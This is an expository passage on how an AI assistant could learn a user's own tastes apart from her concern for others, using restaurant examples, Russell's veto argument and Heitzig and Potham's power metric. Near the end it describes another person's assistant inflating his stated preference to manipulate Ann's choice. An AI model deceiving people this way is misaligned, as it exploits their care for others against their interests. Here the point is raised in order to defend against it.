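Ann's assistant needs her self-regarding preference when she eats alone and when someone else combines everyone's wishes. Suppose Ann prefers Thai by 2, Bob prefers Italian by 1.6, and Ann's caring weight is 0.75. Her effective preference is then 2 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 0.8 in favour of Thai. A friend organising their dinner asks both assistants what their users want and adds up the answers. If Ann's assistant reports 0.8, the total is 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8 and the friend books Italian. If it reports 2, the total is 0.4 and the friend books Thai, which Ann would also have picked for the two of them.

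People who habitually give way can lose out like this repeatedly, because the assistant concedes for them before the organiser considers the other person's wishes. Ann may also give way because Bob sulks when he doesn't get Italian, and her choices alone may not show whether she does it for that reason or out of affection. The assistant can tell her that she picked Bob's favourite on nine of her last ten turns and ask whether she wants it to push for her own favourite, but it shouldn't decide for her that she is too generous.

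If Ann wants the assistant to be kind to someone else, it needs that person's self-regarding preference too, as the simulated kitchen showed.

### Deciding without knowing the split

Often the assistant can't separate a person's own taste from how much they care about others. The earlier table gave four explanations that fitted Ann's dinners with Bob equally well, and they put her own taste for Thai at 3.5, 3, 0.3 or 5.1. If she is eating alone, the assistant doesn't need to know which is right, because she prefers Thai in all four.

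The voucher for the Italian restaurant, worth 4 units to Ann, makes the choice harder. Italian is now better by 0.5, 1 or 3.7 units in the first three cases, and Thai is better by 1.1 in the fourth. If all four are equally likely, booking Italian is better by about 1 unit on average. It is also safer, since Ann could lose at most 1.1 units, compared with 3.7 if the assistant booked Thai. Asking her first adds another 1.1 / 4 = 0.275 units on average, because she would get Thai in the one case where she wants it. So if the question would bother her by less than 0.275 units, the assistant should ask.

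Russell proves a general version of this. A robot that lets a person veto its plan does at least as well on average as one that goes ahead without asking, as long as the person knows what they want and asking has no downside. The advantage disappears only when the robot is certain that the person would agree.

The wording of the question matters as well. Bergstrom discusses a survey that asked how much a household would pay for a programme to increase the whooping crane population by 10 percent. People could think this means how much they would give if everything depended on them, or how much tax they would accept if everyone like them had to pay it. For shared projects, he suggests asking people how much they value the benefits to themselves, ignoring benefits to others. Ann's assistant could similarly ask what she would order if she were eating alone. It should ask in private, because she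 may give a different answer in front of Bob.

The answer may still mix several motives, including warm glow, the pleasure of giving. Economists disagree about whether to include warm glow in measures of economic value (Bishop 2018). Ann's pleasure in treating Bob to dinner is her own, so counting it wouldn't count Bob's benefit twice.

If Ann doesn't want to answer questions, the assistant can look at what she orders when she eats alone and how her orders change depending on who she eats with. It should treat those changes as weaker evidence when she chose her companion herself. Bergerault and colleagues' approach suggests that the assistant should concentrate on evidence that would change the decision at hand. The assistant could also arrange the most informative dinners, but it should have Ann's permission because it would be experimenting on her friendships.

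Looking for a better option may help more than improving the estimate. Suppose a third plan for Saturday, R, gives Ann 4 units and Bob 3. Its self-regarding sum is 7, which is higher than P's or Q's. If Bob is selfish, R also has the highest effective sum for any λ_A from 0 to 1. The assistant can choose R without measuring Ann's caring weight precisely or settling the argument about double counting.

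The restaurant examples would also make a simple test for language models. A tester could describe only Ann's dinners with Bob, then ask what she would choose alone with the voucher. A good answer would be that the dinners don't settle this and that it would help to ask her. The tester could then add a few of her solo meals and check whether the model's answer changes in the right direction. A model that gave a confident answer both times might have guessed correctly, but it wouldn't have shown that it could distinguish Ann's own tastes from her concern for Bob.

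### Giving people choices instead

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a robot that tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of goals they might have. They propose that the robot should form no beliefs about people's actual goals, arguing that preferences change and that behaviour doesn't identify them.

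For each possible goal, the robot estimates the probability V that the person would reach it if they tried. It then measures their power in bits:

power = log₂ Σ V^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals. Setting ζ above 1 makes reliable options count for more than gambles. Someone who can choose among k goals and be sure of reaching any of them has log₂ k bits.

When the robot combines different people's power, it gives extra protection to those who have little. With one of the settings Heitzig and Potham recommend, each person contributes −1/k to the total at a given moment if all outcomes are certain. The table applies this to Ann and Bob's dinner.

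| Arrangement | Ann's options | Bob's options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant books for both | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Ann picks any of 16 restaurants for both | 16 | 1 | −1.06 |
| Each picks one of two stalls at a food hall | 2 | 2 | −1 |

The food hall has the highest total, because no number of extra options for Ann can make up for Bob having none. The assistant doesn't need to know their tastes or caring weights, and Ann can still use her choice to please Bob. The measure uses the probability of reaching goals, so it also avoids comparing how much different people enjoy reaching them.

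This suits an assistant that controls what people are able to do, but it is less useful for choosing a birthday present, because the measure doesn't distinguish goals Ann cares about from goals she would never pursue. The robot still needs a model of people's behaviour, including how reliably they choose, what social norms they follow and what they expect of each other. Heitzig and Potham say only that their approach might be safer than maximising utility directly.

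### Who else could use Ann's caring weight?

Heitzig and Potham's approach also has a privacy advantage, because the robot needs no data on any particular person's goals. A value learner that estimates caring weights would hold information about how much people care about each other, which might show that Ann cares less about Cara than Cara thinks. It would also need data on Bob's and Cara's tastes, although they may never have agreed to let Ann's assistant study them.

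When OpenAI introduced group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, it said the system would not use personal memories in them or create new ones from them. This stops an assistant from revealing to Bob what Ann told it in private. But it also prevents the assistant from using the record of her solo choices, which is some of the best evidence for separating her taste from her concern for him.

An assistant can reveal Ann's caring weight through its actions, even if it never discloses it. If it always books Italian when Ann eats with Bob and Thai when she eats with Cara, who likes Italian as much as Bob does, Cara may infer that Ann cares more about Bob than about her.

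Sellers could also exploit the estimate. Suppose a dessert is worth £8 to Bob, and Ann values an extra pound for him at 50p. A restaurant that knows this can charge her up to £4 to treat him. If it convinces her that the dessert is worth £16 to him, it can charge £8. It couldn't do this to a selfish person, and the more Ann cares about Bob, the more it can overcharge her.

Bob's assistant could use the same trick. Suppose Ann likes Thai by 1 and has a caring weight of 0.75, while Bob prefers Italian by 1. Her effective preference is 0.25, so she leans towards Thai. If Bob's assistant tells her that he prefers Italian by 2, her effective preference falls to −0.5 and she leans towards Italian. Ann's assistant could protect her by comparing such claims with what Bob orders when he is paying for himself, if he has agreed to share those orders.
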